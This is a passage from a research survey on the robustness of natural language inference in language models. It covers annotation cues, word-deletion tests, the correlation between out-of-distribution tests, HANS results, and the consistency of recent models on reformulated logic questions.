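To exclude memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 problems that none of the models can have seen. The premises come from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two models outside the test, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses in one of two styles:

- **MNLI style (168 problems):** the models followed MNLI's instructions and saw examples from its training data.
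- **Cue-free (148 problems):** the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

The remaining 52 problems pair sentences from the first and the current version of a new Wikipedia article. The classifier trained on MNLI hypotheses scored 65.5 percent on the MNLI-style problems and 41.9 percent on the cue-free ones, so the two styles differ in the cues it learned in training.

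| Model | Intact, MNLI style | Intact, cue-free | R without nouns, MNLI style | R without nouns, cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
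| GPT-4o | 98.2 | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98.2 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

All eight models kept more accuracy on the MNLI-style problems when the nouns were removed. Memorisation can't explain this, because the problems are new. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the groups are small and the difference between them has a standard error of roughly 7 to 9 points. The difference is more than twice its standard error only for Qwen and the two OLMo models, the three that relied on hypothesis cues in MNLI itself. For the other five, a comparison within the MNLI-style problems gives stronger evidence. Without nouns, the models lost 11 to 28 points less on easy problems than on hard ones, and this difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight.

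With only nouns and verbs left, the advantage moved to the cue-free problems. The researchers attribute this reversal to the loss of cues such as "not", but the deletion can also change the right answer. Suppose the premise says that a council approved a plan, and the hypothesis is "The council did not approve the plan". The deletion reduces the hypothesis to "council did approve plan", which the premise entails. A model that predicts "entailment" is then correct, but it is marked wrong because the label is still "contradiction". Negation words appear in 39 percent of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones, so wrong labels may explain part of the reversal. The results without nouns do not have this problem, because that deletion leaves the negation in place.

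The models scored 93 to 98 percent on intact cue-free problems, so they can do without MNLI's best-known cues, but these problems were probably clear and fairly easy. Fourteen unpaid volunteers, none of them a native speaker of English, labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if every label it received matched the intended one. Most pairs received just one label. Before this selection, the volunteers' labels for the generated pairs matched the intended ones 85.6 percent of the time.

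The hypotheses may also contain new kinds of cues. Proebsting and Poliak found strong artefacts in hypotheses written by language models, and a classifier trained on MNLI would not detect patterns specific to GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The study used one prompt per task, and a different wording could change the absolute scores.

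### Does success on one test predict success on another?

Researchers often treat one out-of-distribution test as a measure of overall generalisation. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked whether this is justified. They fine-tuned four sizes of OPT and three sizes of OLMo2 on at most 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI, then tested each model on seven other datasets. They removed the neutral problems, so chance accuracy is 50 percent. The table shows results for the largest model of each family after training on 128 SNLI examples.

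| Test set | Contents | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | Photo captions | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | Ten genres of text | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | General entailment problems | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | Templates that break three heuristics | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | Problems written to fool a model | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | Problems about what a pronoun refers to | 52.0 | 73.9 |
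| PAWS | Paraphrase problems made by scrambling words | 49.7 | 69.6 |

Anyone who tested only on SciTail would conclude that OPT generalises much better, and anyone who tested only on PAWS would conclude the opposite.

Scores on different tests can rise together simply because a model gets better at the task it is training on. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured every model at several points during training. For each test set d, they fitted a curve f that predicts the score on d from the in-distribution score, and calculated how far the real score was from the prediction:

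residual on d = score on d − f(in-distribution score)

If the curve predicts 60 percent on HANS and the model scores 64, the residual is 4 points. The correlation between the residuals on two test sets is the partial correlation. It is positive if models that do better than predicted on one set also tend to do so on the other.

They found no general pattern. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not become stronger with model size, and training on SNLI rather than MNLI made little difference. They advise using several out-of-distribution tests before making claims about generalisation.

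The lack of a pattern may be partly due to noise. Many of the smaller models scored close to 50 percent on HANS, ANLI and PAWS, so their residuals contain little information about ability. The models answer "yes" or "no", and a shift towards "no" during training would raise scores on tests with many non-entailments and lower them on tests with many entailments. This alone could produce positive or negative correlations between tests, and plain accuracy does not correct for it.

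None of the seven sets consists of edited SNLI or MNLI problems, so the study is only indirect evidence about drops in accuracy on such problems. Its results are consistent with Joshi and He's finding that training RoBERTa on one kind of edit improved accuracy on that kind and sometimes reduced it on others.

### Results for current language models

HANS scores for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, as are their scores on NLI problems edited by people. The published drops in accuracy come mainly from older or smaller models. MERGE includes only two small language models, and *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo.

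Researchers still use HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base scored 84.6 percent on MNLI but only 9.5 percent on the HANS problems where the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a LLaMA and a Qwen model fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI got 39.2 and 45.1 percent of the non-entailed HANS problems right, and a new training method raised these scores to 47.5 and 50.3 percent. These scores are well above the 12 percent that McCoy and colleagues reported for BERT, but random guessing would get half of the problems right. They also come from models fine-tuned on MNLI, which may have taught them the heuristics, rather than from models that answer from a prompt.

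The closest evidence on newer models comes from logic questions. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 questions and four reformulations of each, using double negation, the passive voice and similar changes. Most reformulations keep the original answer, but some reverse it. The models tested date from April 2026 or earlier. The table gives their accuracy on the original questions and the share of questions for which they got all five versions right. The middle column is a range calculated from the published percentages for each kind of change.

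| Model | Original questions | Reformulations | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 88–90 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 96–97 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 94–99 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 96–99 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 98–100 | 96.9 |

Gu and Chen stress the gap of 38.6 points between GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy and its consistency, but consistency requires five right answers to a question, while accuracy requires only one. The model's accuracy fell by only about 10 points on the reformulations. GPT-5.4's fell by 2 to 3 points, and the other three models' by at most about 1 point. GPT-5.4-mini was inconsistent on 139 questions, but on at least 115 of them it got just one version wrong.

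GPT-5.4-mini had the most trouble with contrapositives. In one original question, the model is told that the ground is wet if it is raining and that it is raining, and must say whether the ground is wet. The reformulation begins with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The two rules are logically equivalent, but applying the second takes an extra step, so the reformulation is also harder. With more reasoning, the model's consistency rose from 60.3 to 85.4 percent.

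More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 overall. Its consistency rose from 50 to 94 percent on nested negations but fell from 92 to 20 percent on questions about "all" and "some". The fall occurred because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, which was always wrong according to the answer key. Gu and Chen call these answers overcautious. Some may be defensible if the questions involve inferring "some" from "all", since in modern logic "all unicorns are white" is true even if there are no unicorns, while "some unicorns are white" is not. The researchers checked the answers themselves and did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

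*Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made symbolic edits to logic problems and found, as Verma and colleagues did with paraphrases, that accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Larger failures appear when the edit should change the answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that, on negated questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer in 52 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40 percent.
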